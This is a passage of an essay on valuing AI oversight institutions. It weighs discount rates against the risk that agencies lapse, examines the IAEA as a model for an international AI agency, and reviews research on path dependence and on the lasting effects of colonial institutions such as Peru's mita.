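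But this reply assumes that people spend the returns on their investments. If they reinvested a fifth of the returns, each pound of displaced investment would count as £3.50. If they always reinvested more than about 43%, the lost consumption would grow faster than 3% a year and no finite factor could account for it. The case for 7% is therefore much stronger when the displaced money would have kept compounding. Cordes accepts the shadow price in theory but warns that government agencies may struggle to apply it consistently.

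The right discount rate for AI governance depends heavily on how much private investment a policy displaces. A testing centre that costs $10m a year displaces very little, whereas a rule that delayed new models or data centres could displace a great deal. Even then, a company's expected 7% return would overstate the loss to society if the investment would have helped to cause the accident that the rule prevents.

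### How often American agencies end

The current administration's deregulation accounts use a 7% discount rate and, unusually, presume that rules last for ever. *Accounting Methods under Executive Order 14192*, guidance from OIRA, the OMB office that reviews regulations, allows agencies to assume otherwise only if they have a specific and credible reason. A rule that costs $200m a year therefore counts as a cost of $2.9bn. OIRA gives comparability and simpler arithmetic as reasons for the presumption, which amounts to a lapse rate of zero. If the rule had a 4.6% chance of lapsing each year, its cost would be about $1.6bn.

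Political scientists have measured how long agencies themselves last, with very different results. In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), Herbert Kaufman found that of 175 organisations that existed within the US executive branch in 1923, 148 (about 85%) still existed in 1973. He defined survival generously, counting an organisation even if its name, staff and duties had changed, as long as an identifiable unit had continued throughout. If the risk was the same every year, his result implies an annual lapse rate of about 0.33% and an average life of about 300 years.

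David Lewis challenged that picture in *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), which found that 62% of agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had ended by 1997. Turning this into a yearly rate requires an assumption about when the agencies were created, because one created in 1990 had far less time to end than one created in 1950. If the government created agencies at a steady pace and they all faced the same risk every year, the lapse rate was about 4.6% a year, for an average life of about 22 years. Even if every agency had dated from 1946, the rate would have been 1.9% a year, nearly six times Kaufman's.

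Much of the gap comes from differences between the two samples. Kaufman's agencies had already survived until 1923, some for more than a century, and his method missed any agency created after 1923 and closed before 1973. Lewis followed agencies from birth, so his sample includes short-lived ones. He also defined survival more strictly, so a reorganisation could count as the end of an agency even if other parts of government took over its work. For a centre founded in 2023, Lewis's sample is the better comparison, though a very rough one, since it covers everything from small offices to large regulators.

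Lewis also found that agencies were at greater risk of termination when opponents of the politicians who had created them came to power. The AI Safety Institute faced this risk after only fourteen months, when Trump returned to office, and survived with a different name and remit.

Assuming a constant yearly risk is a simplification. Daniel Carpenter and Lewis, in *Political Learning from Rare Events* (2004), found that the risk of termination rose during an agency's first years and then declined. Their explanation was that serious failures are rare, so politicians need time to learn whether an agency is any good, and an agency that survives this period has a record in its favor.

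This matters for deciding when to protect an institution. Suppose that the invented body's rules have an 8% chance of lapsing in each of their first ten years and a 1% chance in each year after that. At a 3% discount rate, the benefits are worth £508m. Halving the risk in the first decade would add £205m, while halving the later risk, which applies for ever, would add only £44m. Early protection is worth more because if the rules lapse early, all their later benefits are lost.

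### Lapse against discounting

If the hypothetical body's rules lapsed as often as the agencies in these studies ended, the lapse rate would matter as much as the dispute over the discount rate in Circular A-4. The table applies each study's rate as a constant yearly risk.

| Discount rate | Costs | Benefits if the rules are permanent | Benefits at a 0.33% lapse rate (from Kaufman) | Benefits at a 4.6% lapse rate (from Lewis) |
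|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | £702m | £363m | £346m | £209m |
| 3% | £853m | £1,240m | £1,114m | £467m |
| 2% | £898m | £2,051m | £1,755m | £593m |

With Kaufman's rate, the body passes at discount rates of 2% and 3% but not at 7%. With the rate from Lewis's data, it fails at all three, and even without discounting it would only just pass, with benefits of £1,037m against costs of £1,000m. Someone who expects AI rules to last about as long as the agencies Lewis studied has little reason to argue about whether 2% or 3% is correct, at least for a body with these costs and benefits.

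Lowering the lapse rate can also raise the benefits more than lowering the discount rate. If a law reduced the yearly lapse rate from 4.6% to 2%, the benefits at a 3% discount rate would rise by £262m. Cutting the discount rate from 3% to 2%, with the lapse rate still at 4.6%, would raise them by £126m. This is the best economic case for writing the American centre into law, as Obernolte's bill would. Transformer argues that a legal basis would protect the centre from political pressure and help it attract talented staff. However, no one has shown that a law would cut the lapse rate by that much, and later Congresses could still decline to fund the centre.

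### When a body and its work come apart

An agency created by statute can still close, as the Office of Technology Assessment did in 1995. Congress created the office in 1972 to give members expert advice on new technologies, and it produced about 750 reports and other publications. Republicans stopped funding it after they won both chambers in 1994. Congress never repealed the law that established the office, so it still has a legal basis, though it has had no staff for three decades.

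Some of the office's work continued elsewhere. European parliaments had already set up similar offices, and in 2002 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, began doing technology assessments. Treating the closure as the end of the office's effects would therefore undervalue it. But not all of the new work can be credited to the office, because Congress might have asked its auditors for technology assessments even if the office had never existed. Members of Congress also had no comparable source of advice for about seven years after the closure.

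The lapse rate can account for successors. Suppose that whenever a body closes, there is a 50% chance that another takes over its work without a break, and that the successor faces the same yearly risk of closure. A 4.6% yearly risk of closure then becomes a 2.3% yearly risk that the work stops. With that lower risk, the invented body narrowly passes at a 2% discount rate but still fails at 3%. To pass at 3%, it would need about a 72% chance of a successor at each closure.

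The AI centre shows how an agency can survive but lose one of its functions. By Kaufman's definition, it has existed continuously since 2023, because the same unit has remained inside NIST under all three names. Its testing has continued too. But from June 2026 outside researchers and the public could no longer read new assessments, so any benefit that depended on publication stopped. A survival study would not record this loss, because the centre did not close. The testing may also have lost some of its effect. Transformer reported that the centre's evaluations of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models seemed to have had little influence on the government's decision to block them.

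It is also unclear how much would be lost if the centre closed. Transformer found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's published safety documents for several recent models listed multiple vulnerabilities discovered by the British institute and none discovered by the American one. The American tests may still have found some, since companies choose what to publish and some of the work may be classified. But the American centre deserves less credit for any problems the British institute would have found anyway, however long the centre lasts.

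A bill that two House members introduced in November could take away the centre's main task. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to powerful models before release, and generally to follow its recommendations before deploying them. The centre might then lose much of its purpose, while government testing before release gained legal force for the first time in the United States.

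## The International Atomic Energy Agency as a model for an AI agency

The British and American institutes each depend on one government, which can change their remit or stop funding them. An international agency would be harder for any single government to undo. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna. US president Dwight Eisenhower proposed it in December 1953, and it came into being in July 1957.

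The agency promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology and checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors measure stocks of uranium and plutonium, compare the results with each plant's records, and fit seals and cameras that show whether anyone has moved material between visits. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in 1970, members without nuclear weapons accept these checks on all their nuclear material. In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers will negotiate towards disarmament.

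*UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side* (Accascina, 2026) explains why the International Atomic Energy Agency appeals to people who want international control of AI. Its inspectors work inside nuclear facilities, and countries with no nuclear industry benefit from checks they could not have organised alone. The UN has no technical staff who can examine an AI company's work in the same way. Accascina, a former UN official, also sees a political parallel. The United States and China produce most advanced AI, and neither is keen to open its laboratories to international inspectors. Nuclear technology was similarly concentrated in the United States and the Soviet Union in 1953, yet the agency existed four years later.

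### Proposals for an AI agency in 2026

OpenAI's leaders wrote in 2023 that the most powerful AI would probably need something like the IAEA. In the summer of 2026, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a US-led forum modeled on the IAEA. According to Görgen (2026), in *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*, the forum would set world standards and make access to the technology depend on following them.

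On 21 September, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI systems pass certain levels of capability (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, who launched the call with the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, compared the proposed body to the IAEA (Anews, *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development*, 2026). Stubb also favoured a body like the IAEA within the UN, but he wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject the idea only because of the UN's involvement (DCNews, *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*).

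The call is not binding and leaves the capability thresholds to later negotiations. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) does not list the United States, China, Britain or France among the signatories. The Star's *UN touts panel for 'human control' of AI at global summit* (2026) quotes the White House adviser Michael Kratsios as saying in February, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He repeated that position in September at the Security Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, which the Center on International Cooperation describes in *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). China, meanwhile, founded the World AI Cooperation Organization with 28 other countries in July, as Görgen notes.

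The UN's existing bodies study and discuss AI but do not inspect anything. A scientific panel of 40 experts assesses the evidence, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. Governments, companies and researchers met in Geneva in July for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The next is scheduled for May 2027 in New York (Johnson, *From AI to 'killer robots'*). On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked member states to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026).

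Matthias Spielkamp, the head of the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thinks that efforts to reach a world agreement on AI waste time. He told a news agency, in a report carried by cash.ch as *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, that an agreement would take years, while the European Union and the United States could already use existing laws against AI companies. The delay matters more if the benefits would be short-lived. At a 3% discount rate, starting a permanent stream of benefits four years late reduces its present value by about 11%. But if the danger lasts only for the next ten years, missing the first four loses about 44% of the value. Someone who expects the worst risks soon therefore has good reason to favour enforcing existing laws first, even if an agency would be worth having later.

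### The cut-off date of 1 January 1967

Supporters of an agency can reply that its founding would also influence what governments do for decades. Accascina argues that AI companies and their home governments are already settling how oversight will work, and that later officials will find it easier to extend those arrangements than to build an international alternative. In his view, the years 1953 to 1957 set the structure of nuclear oversight for the next 70 years.

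The IAEA's founders settled only part of the inspection system it has today. Under the 1957 statute, a country generally faced inspections only if it received nuclear help through the agency or otherwise agreed to them. More than a decade later, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty introduced checks on all the nuclear material of its members without nuclear weapons. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside its declared facilities. In 1997 the agency's board approved a stronger model agreement, the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to more sites and information in countries that accept it. Much of what people now admire about the IAEA therefore came 13 to 40 years after its founding, although having an agency already in place made those later steps easier.

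The NPT contains a better example of a founding rule that lasted. Under Article IX, a country counts as a nuclear-weapon state only if it had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualify: the United States, Russia (as the Soviet Union's successor), Britain, France and China. India first tested a device in 1974 and Pakistan in 1998, so either could join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, which would mean giving up its weapons. South Africa dismantled its six bombs before it joined in 1991.

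Changing the date would be very difficult. A majority of the treaty's roughly 190 members would have to approve the amendment, including all five recognised nuclear powers and every treaty member then on the IAEA's 35-seat board. The same groups would then have to ratify it. Even then, it would bind only the countries that had ratified it.

The voting rule only partly explains why the treaty's cutoff date has not changed. Recognising India as a nuclear-weapon state would reward it for developing weapons outside the treaty, and Pakistan would ask for the same status. Countries that had given up the option of building a bomb might reconsider that commitment. When the United States wanted nuclear trade with India, it persuaded the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the countries that coordinate nuclear export rules, to grant India an exemption in 2008 rather than trying to change the date. The exemption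 greatly reduced the rule's disadvantages for India but did not change its status under the treaty.

### Why early choices persist

Economists first studied path dependence in detail through competing technologies. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), Brian Arthur showed how a small early lead could grow when each new user made a technology more attractive to the next. Setup costs are one source of this advantage. Once governments have paid for the IAEA's laboratories and trained its inspectors, a rival inspectorate would have to pay for its own before it could do useful work. Learning has a similar effect, because inspectors and plant operators get better at the system they already use.

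Coordination can be even more powerful. Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) uses the example of the standard English keyboard. Typists learned the layout that offices already had, and offices bought the machines that typists could already use, so neither had much reason to switch alone. AI safety tests could spread in the same way. If most large markets accepted one test, developers would have to run it anyway, and a country that required a different one would add costs for companies that wanted to sell there.

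Douglass North extended the argument to laws and political systems in *Institutions, Institutional Change and Economic Performance* (1990). Companies, lawyers and officials learn skills that are useful under the existing rules, which gives them an interest in defending those rules. In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000), Paul Pierson argued that political rules should be even more persistent than technologies, because nobody can sell a better treaty to individual customers the way an inventor can try to sell a better keyboard. Politicians may also deliberately make their rules hard to change because they expect their opponents to take office one day.

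James Mahoney pointed out in *Path Dependence in Historical Sociology* (2000) that an institution can survive against the wishes of most of those it affects if it gives enough power to the few who benefit. In 1945, the UN Charter gave the Security Council's permanent members a veto, including over changes to the Charter, and the council's permanent membership still reflects the world of that year, as the Stimson Center observes. In a November 2026 poll on who should succeed Guterres as Secretary-General, two of the five permanent members opposed the favourite, Rebeca Grynspan, and three opposed Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, according to ABC Color's *Grynspan recibe dos vetos en otro sondeo de aspirantes* (2026). Opposition from one permanent member is enough to stop a candidate. A founding rule for an AI agency could be just as durable if it gave today's leading AI powers a veto over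 amendments.

For Mahoney, a lasting rule is path dependent only if the process that produced it began with an event that earlier conditions did not make likely. The 1967 cut-off meets this test less well than it first appears to. China first tested a bomb in October 1964 and the next country to do so was India, in May 1974, so any cut-off date between those tests would have produced the same five nuclear-weapon states. The choice of date therefore mattered much less than the decision to close the list at all. A treaty that recognised any country with a tested bomb would have treated India very differently after 1974.

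In political science, a critical juncture is a period when choices are unusually likely to have lasting effects. *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?* (Nagar and Eaves, 2026) argues that AI will create one, and compares it to the Black Death as described by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson in *Why Nations Fail*. The plague made labour scarce across Europe. In the west, workers gained bargaining power and feudalism weakened, while in the east, lords used their power to hold down wages and serfdom grew stronger.

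The comparison only weakly supports the idea that founders can choose freely at critical junctures. The plague had opposite results in eastern and western Europe because their institutions already differed. If the same is true of AI, the distribution of power before an agency exists may determine its rules more than the arguments at its founding conference. Critical junctures are also hard to recognise while they are happening, since upheaval can end with the old arrangements still in place.

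### How much an early push is worth

The Pólya urn, a simple model from probability theory, shows why timing can matter so much. An urn contains one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this forever. If the first ball is red, the chance of drawing red next rises to two thirds. The share of red balls eventually settles towards a fixed value, but before the first draw every value from 0% to 100% is equally likely, so the expected final share is 50%.

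The expected final share always equals the current share. Suppose that r of the n balls in the urn are red. The next draw raises the number of red balls to r + 1 with probability r/n, and otherwise leaves it at r. The expected share after the draw is therefore

(r + r/n)/(n + 1) = r/n

The share of red balls can move a long way in either direction, but on average it doesn't change. Adding one red ball at the start raises the share, and therefore the expected final share, from 50% to 67%. When the urn already holds 50 balls of each colour, an extra red ball raises it only to 51/101, or about 50.5%.

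| Balls of each colour before the extra red one | Expected final share of red | Chance that red ends with a majority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 55% | 62% |
| 50 | 50.5% | 54% |

The early ball has about 34 times the effect of the late one. Someone who waited until there were 50 of each colour would have to add 50 red balls to raise the expected share of red to two thirds.

The model can be applied to the invented body whose rules prevent £50m of harm a year from the eleventh year. Suppose red balls represent those rules, blue balls represent rules that achieve nothing, and the harm prevented depends on red's expected final share. At a 3% discount rate, full adoption of permanent rules is worth £1,240m. One extra red ball at the start is then worth about £207m, compared with about £6m for one added when there are 50 of each colour. The early ball is worth only about £100m if the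 rules have a 3% chance of lapsing each year, and about £61m if they are permanent but the discount rate is 7%.

The early founder may also choose the wrong colour. If a mistake does as much harm as a correct choice does good, an early ball is worth more than a late one even when the founder is only 51.5% sure of the right colour now and would be certain later. This low threshold depends on two features of the urn. The person who waits can add only one ball, whereas a government with better information might put far more effort behind its choice. The urn also never empties, but if a new kind of AI made the old rules irrelevant, countries would in effect start again with one ball of each colour, losing the early advantage. A yearly chance of such a restart reduces the value of the first ball in the same way as a lapse rate.

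### Liebowitz and Margolis's objection

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued that many accounts of path dependence show persistence without showing that it did any harm. They began with the keyboard. David had cited US Navy experiments in which typists who switched to August Dvorak's rival layout became fast enough to repay the cost of retraining within ten days. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis found that the Navy's tests were badly controlled and that Dvorak had probably been involved in them. A more careful government study in 1956 found no case for retraining. They also argued that employers would have made the switch if it had paid for itself so quickly.

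Their *Path Dependence, Lock-in, and History* (1995) turned this into a general test. A choice may persist because it is as good as any other, or people may regret it later even though they chose sensibly with what they knew. It counts as an avoidable mistake only if people knew of a better, feasible alternative at the time. Liebowitz and Margolis thought convincing examples of such mistakes were rare, since people who can see a better option usually have a reason to take it.

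By that standard, the NPT's cut-off date may have been the best rule available, even though it was unfair to later nuclear powers. An open list of recognized nuclear powers would have given every ambitious government another reason to test a bomb, and the existing powers would probably not have joined a treaty that required them to disarm at once. The closed list's survival for nearly sixty years is no evidence that different founders would have done better.

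Pierson's account of politics answers part of the objection. The argument that employers would have adopted a better keyboard relies on competition, and countries face much weaker pressure to replace a bad treaty. A government that takes on the burden of reforming one shares the benefits with every other country. A bad rule can therefore survive in politics even when many people know of a better one. David instead replied in later essays that path dependence describes how an outcome came about and does not require the outcome to be inefficient. Two possible rules might produce the same total benefit but distribute it very differently. Indian diplomats could cite the difference between their country's status and China's as an example.

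A practical reply is that founders can be fairly sure they will regret some of their rules, even if they cannot know which ones. A treaty without a workable way to correct such rules could then fail even the strict test, because a better option was available from the start.

Given this objection, anyone who wants to fund an AI agency because its founding rules will last still needs evidence that a particular rule is better than what would otherwise have applied, and that the founders could secure it. If the rule is worse, the loss grows the longer the rule lasts.

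### How long international organisations last

On the available figures, international organisations end less often than the American agencies that David Lewis studied. Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's *Death of International Organizations* (2020) covers 561 intergovernmental organisations that states created between 1815 and 2015, and finds that more than a third had ended. Outside shocks such as major wars were a leading immediate cause, and young organisations with few members were especially vulnerable.

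If the typical organisation had been at risk of ending for about half a century, those totals imply a lapse rate of roughly 1% a year, or about a 39% chance of ending within fifty years. At that lapse rate and a 3% discount rate, the hypothetical body narrowly passes, with benefits worth £921m against costs of £853m. It failed badly at the 4.6% lapse rate from Lewis's data.

*Institutional Design for a Post-Liberal Order* (Maria Debre and Hylke Dijkstra, 2021) examines which features helped 150 international organisations survive between 1815 and 2014. Only the size of the permanent staff had a significant effect, and organisations with larger staffs coped better with pressure. Clauses that make a treaty more flexible had no significant effect. This result suggests that the IAEA, with about 2,500 staff, is relatively likely to survive. Accascina's suggestion for AI, a small UN unit that evaluates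 models by voluntary agreement, would be cheap and quick to start but more vulnerable to pressure. Hiring more people would not necessarily make the unit safer, however, because governments may give large staffs to organisations they already intend to keep.

International organisations can also survive after they have stopped achieving much. Julia Gray's *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018) examined international economic organisations, such as regional trade blocs, between 1948 and 2013. About 52% were working, about 10% were dead, and the remaining 38% were what she calls zombies, which still operated but made little progress towards their goals. She found that organisations were more likely to stay active if they could attract good staff and had some freedom from their member governments.

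A study that counted only the closed organisations in Gray's sample would have missed about four fifths of the failures. If every organisation had faced constant risks over the same period, the yearly chance of ceasing to work would have been about six times the yearly chance of closing. This ratio may not carry over to AI, because the sample consists of trade blocs rather than safety agencies, and organisations that stop working without closing can revive. If it does carry over, a 1% yearly risk of closure would imply about a 6% yearly risk that the work stops. The hypothetical body would probably still be open in fifty years, but its benefits would fall from £921m to £389m, and it would fail the cost-benefit test by a wide margin.

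The IAEA certainly still does substantive work, but its inspections depend on governments letting its staff in. In September 2026 Grossi said that, apart from one visit to a power station in June, the agency had done no verification on the ground in Iran for more than six months, according to *AIEA estima que capacidade de energia nuclear pode mais que triplicar* (2026). He added that North Korea was continuing its weapons programme. North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT in 2003 and first tested a bomb three years later.

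The agency's successes are hard to measure for a different reason. Inspections were only one of several things that may have limited the spread of nuclear weapons. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and only nine do today. Bombs are expensive, American alliances protected many countries that could have built one, and the United States directly pressured South Korea and Taiwan to stop their weapons programmes. Inspections probably helped by making countries' promises not to build weapons easier to believe, but nobody can say with much confidence how many more nuclear powers there would be without inspections.

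### What the nuclear comparison leaves out

Nuclear inspectors can count physical material. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and making either takes large, expensive facilities. A trained AI model is a set of files that anyone with access can copy. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told Lenta.ru in October 2026 that an IAEA for AI was unlikely because the spread of AI would be so hard to control. The closest equivalents to uranium are the specialised chips and large data centres that developers use for training. Inspectors could count those, but they would not learn from the count what a model could do or who already had a copy.

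AI also changes much faster than nuclear technology did. Three and a half years passed between Eisenhower's speech and the IAEA's founding. Nagar and Eaves cite METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, which found that the length of the software tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months. At that pace, that length would grow about 75-fold in the time it took to create the agency. Growth may well be faster now, since *How Fast Is Autonomous AI Cyber Capability Advancing?* (2026), by Britain's AI Security Institute, points to a doubling time of about four months.

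When a technology changes quickly, early rules are more likely to lock in the wrong measure. In 2023 an executive order from the Biden administration required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. The threshold was a sensible first guess, but developers have since found ways to make models more capable by letting them calculate for longer when they answer a question, which a threshold on training does not capture. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but if the same number had been in a treaty as hard to amend as the NPT, governments could have been stuck with it for decades. The leaders who signed the September call asked for thresholds based on capability, which are closer to the actual danger but harder to measure.

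One solution is to make the agency durable and its technical rules easy to change. Members of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, can tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers by a two-thirds vote, and the new limits bind every member without another round of ratification. An AI treaty could let members change capability thresholds in the same way. But countries would be agreeing to rules they had not yet seen, which would make powerful ones less willing to join. Debre and Dijkstra's evidence suggests that this flexibility would not make the agency last longer, but it would keep the rules useful while the agency lasted.

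Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp compared a single international AI body with several separate ones in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance Be Centralised?* (2020). A single body would have more political weight and avoid duplicated work. If well designed, it could also stop countries from taking each dispute to whichever organisation suited them best. But it might be slow and hard to reform, and the more countries it tried to include, the weaker its rules would probably have to be. They concluded that an inadequate central body could be worse than many separate ones, and that governments should watch whether the separate bodies learned to work together.

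China's new organisation, Altman's proposed forum and the UN's efforts make that advice more urgent than it was in 2020. Governments could compare several approaches before putting one into a treaty if these initiatives recognised each other's tests. But if the initiatives adopted incompatible tests, each could build up its own staff, expertise and loyal members, and the division would last for the same reasons that a single agency does.

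## Forced mine labour in colonial Peru, and the evidence that institutions have lasting effects

Counts of closed agencies show how long organisations last, but an organisation's effects can outlast it. Economists try to measure such effects by comparing places that once had different institutions. One of the best-known cases is the mita, a system of forced labour that Spain introduced in parts of Peru and Bolivia in 1573 and abolished in 1812. *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (Dell 2010) estimated that the mita still made people in the affected areas about a quarter poorer nearly two hundred years after it ended. This suggests that an AI regulator founded today might also matter for centuries, depending on how solid the estimate is and how much we can learn about a new institution from an old one.

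The mita forced more than 200 indigenous communities to send a seventh of their adult men to the silver mines of Potosí or the mercury mines of Huancavelica. Some of the men had to travel 1,000 kilometres each way, and their pay was too low to live on. Communities outside the mita's boundary sent nobody.

### Neighbours on either side of a boundary

Dell compared districts just inside the mita boundary with districts just outside it, a method called regression discontinuity. Comparing all the mita districts with the rest of Peru would be misleading, because Spanish officials chose districts that were high in the mountains and close to the mines. Distance from the mines changes gradually, but the labour obligation stopped abruptly at the boundary, so an abrupt change in living standards there is probably an effect of the mita.

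The method works only if nothing else that matters changes abruptly at the boundary. Much of the boundary follows the steep edge of the Andes, so Dell used only a stretch in southern Peru where the land on both sides is about 4,100 metres high. She also checked Spanish tax records from 1572, the year before the mita began, and found that inspectors' assessments of how much each district could pay were nearly identical on the two sides. She left out Cusco, which may owe some of its present wealth to having been the Inca capital. Including it would have made the estimated effect larger.

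Dell estimated that the mita lowered household consumption in 2001 by about 25% and raised the share of children who were stunted (far too short for their age) in 2005 by about six percentage points. In the region as a whole, 40% of children were stunted.

The evidence on height is stronger, since it comes from about 159,000 schoolchildren in 289 districts, while the consumption survey covered only 1,478 households in 71 districts. Dell used three methods to separate any jump at the boundary from gradual changes across the region, based on distance from Potosí, distance from the boundary, or latitude and longitude. All three gave estimates of lost consumption between about 19% and 29%. But the most flexible method, which used latitude and longitude, was too imprecise to rule out zero effect on consumption.

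### From forced labour to missing roads

Dell traces the effect through land ownership. Large landowners did not want to give up their workers for a year in the mines, so Spanish officials discouraged haciendas (estates with a resident workforce) inside the mita area and protected the communities' shared land instead. Dell estimates that the mita had reduced the number of haciendas by about 11 per district by 1689, when the average mita district had only one. In 1940, the share of the rural population living on haciendas was still smaller inside the mita area than outside it, though that difference was less certain.

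After independence, the Peruvian government abolished communal ownership in 1821 without giving peasants titles they could enforce. Would-be landowners in the mita districts then took land through the courts or by violence, and peasants rebelled repeatedly in the 1910s and 1920s. Outside the mita boundary, landowners already had secure property, and they used their political connections to lobby for roads. Those roads remained in place when the government broke up the haciendas after 1969.

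Today the mita districts have about 20 metres of regional road per square kilometre, and Dell estimates that they would have 29 to 36 metres more without the mita. Farmers there are also less likely to sell any of their crops. Dell measured the differences in haciendas, roads and crop sales directly, but her claim that landowners explain the difference in roads is a hypothesis that she supports with historical accounts.

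If this account is right, the effect depended on later decisions. Enforceable land titles in 1821, or a 1950s road programme that treated all districts alike, might have ended much of it. The lapse rate of an institution's effects therefore depends on what later governments do, even after the institution has closed.

The gap between neighbouring districts may also overstate the total harm, because many people fled the mita. In parish records from 1689, 52.5% of people in 14 districts outside the boundary had ancestors whom the authorities had assigned to live elsewhere, compared with 35% in 15 mita districts. Modern surnames also suggest migration, since a community that receives few newcomers tends to have fewer surnames. Carpio and Guerrero (2016), in *Migration as a channel of persistence*, found 47% fewer surnames in mita districts. If healthier or more skilled people were more likely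 to leave, neighbouring districts gained some of what the mita districts lost. A cost-benefit analysis needs the total change on both sides, which a comparison across a boundary cannot provide.

### Settler deaths and modern property rights

Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2001) made a much broader claim about colonial institutions in *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*. They argued that few Europeans settled where they were likely to die of disease, and that colonisers were more likely to set up institutions for extracting wealth in those places. Where Europeans did settle, they created institutions that protected property. Both kinds of institution persisted after independence.

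Rich countries may be able to afford better institutions, so a link between institutions and income does not show which causes which. The three economists therefore looked for something that had shaped institutions but had no other effect on income today, and chose the death rates of Europeans in the colonies. In the 2000 working-paper version, they estimated that institutions explained about three quarters of the differences in income per head between former colonies.

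Albouy (2012), in a comment also called *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, argued that the death rates were unreliable. Only 28 of the 64 countries had a rate from their own territory. The rate for Angola and Uganda, for example, came from a French military campaign in western Mali. The rates for 16 Latin American countries came from the deaths of 19 bishops, multiplied by 4.25 to match French soldiers in Mexico. Soldiers on campaign die of disease more often than soldiers in barracks, and the original study used campaign rates more often for poorer countries with less secure property. When Albouy allowed for this and dropped the borrowed rates, the link between settler deaths and insecure property virtually disappeared.

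Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2012) replied that Albouy had discarded almost 60% of their sample, despite plentiful evidence about European deaths in those places, and had classified the campaigns inconsistently. They reported that their results survived even extreme versions of his objections once they limited the influence of outliers. The dispute continued after the three won the Nobel prize in economics in 2024. *Controversy over recently honored claims* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, relayed a colleague's view that many economists still doubted the data.

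Each side has found a real weakness in the other's case. A death rate from Mali is a poor guide to the death rate in Uganda, but dropping more than half the countries may leave a sample too small to detect a link even if one exists.

### When nearby places resemble each other

A more general criticism applies to both studies. Neighbouring places tend to be alike, so 71 districts in the same mountains count for much less than 71 independent pieces of evidence. Many things also change gradually from one end of a country to the other. If a country is richer in the north than in the south, any historical pattern that also runs from north to south will seem to explain its wealth.

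In *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, Conley and Kelly (2024) illustrated the problem with simulations of 250 imaginary towns. They generated a "historical" pattern and a "modern" one independently, with neighbouring towns realistically similar in each, and then tested for a link between the two. A common method that ignores the similarity between neighbours showed a statistically significant link in 38% of simulations, when it should have done so in only about 5%.

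In *The standard errors of persistence*, Kelly (2019) examined 27 published studies and found that artificial spatial noise often explained the modern data better than the real historical variable. In *Understanding Persistence*, he later added simple controls for geographical trends to 25 studies. The estimated effects typically fell by more than half, and most of the well-known results were no longer significant.

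In their joint paper, Conley and Kelly took one leading result from each of 30 studies. They controlled flexibly for geographical trends and grouped the data into a few large regions, so that similar neighbours would not count as separate evidence. Only two of the 30 results remained significant at the 5% level. Those that did not include the finding in *Reversal of Fortune* (2002), by Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, that former colonies that were relatively rich in 1500 are now relatively poor. The table shows p-values, the probability of finding a link at least as strong as the one observed if none existed.

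| Result | Original p-value | With simple geographical controls | With the full correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mita and household consumption | 0.001 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Settler deaths and property rights | below 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Towns in 1500 and income today | 0.002 | 0.19 | 0.80 |

A high p-value does not show that the mita had no lasting effect. Conley and Kelly stress that they are not trying to disprove individual studies, and that the data may be too poor to settle the question. Their appendix also gives p-values for the mita between 0.06 and 0.19, depending on how many regions they used. Dell's own estimate with latitude and longitude was already too imprecise to rule out zero.

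Dell had also given a reason not to trust the most flexible method automatically. A formula with as many terms as observations would fit the data perfectly without any jump at the boundary, however large the true jump was, so flexible controls can hide a real effect as well as remove a false one. Economists are still refining methods for such boundaries. *Boundary Discontinuity Designs* (2025) sets out Dell's approach alongside an alternative based on each place's distance from the nearest point of the boundary.

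Conley and Kelly re-tested only the consumption result. The stunting estimate draws on many more districts, and the shortage of haciendas in 1689 was large in all three main versions of Dell's analysis. But she calculated the margins of error for both as if neighbouring districts were independent, so they are probably too narrow. The mita's history is well documented, and it remains a plausible case of a lasting effect, but the 25% figure is much less certain than it first appeared.

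### What surviving effects reveal about a new institution

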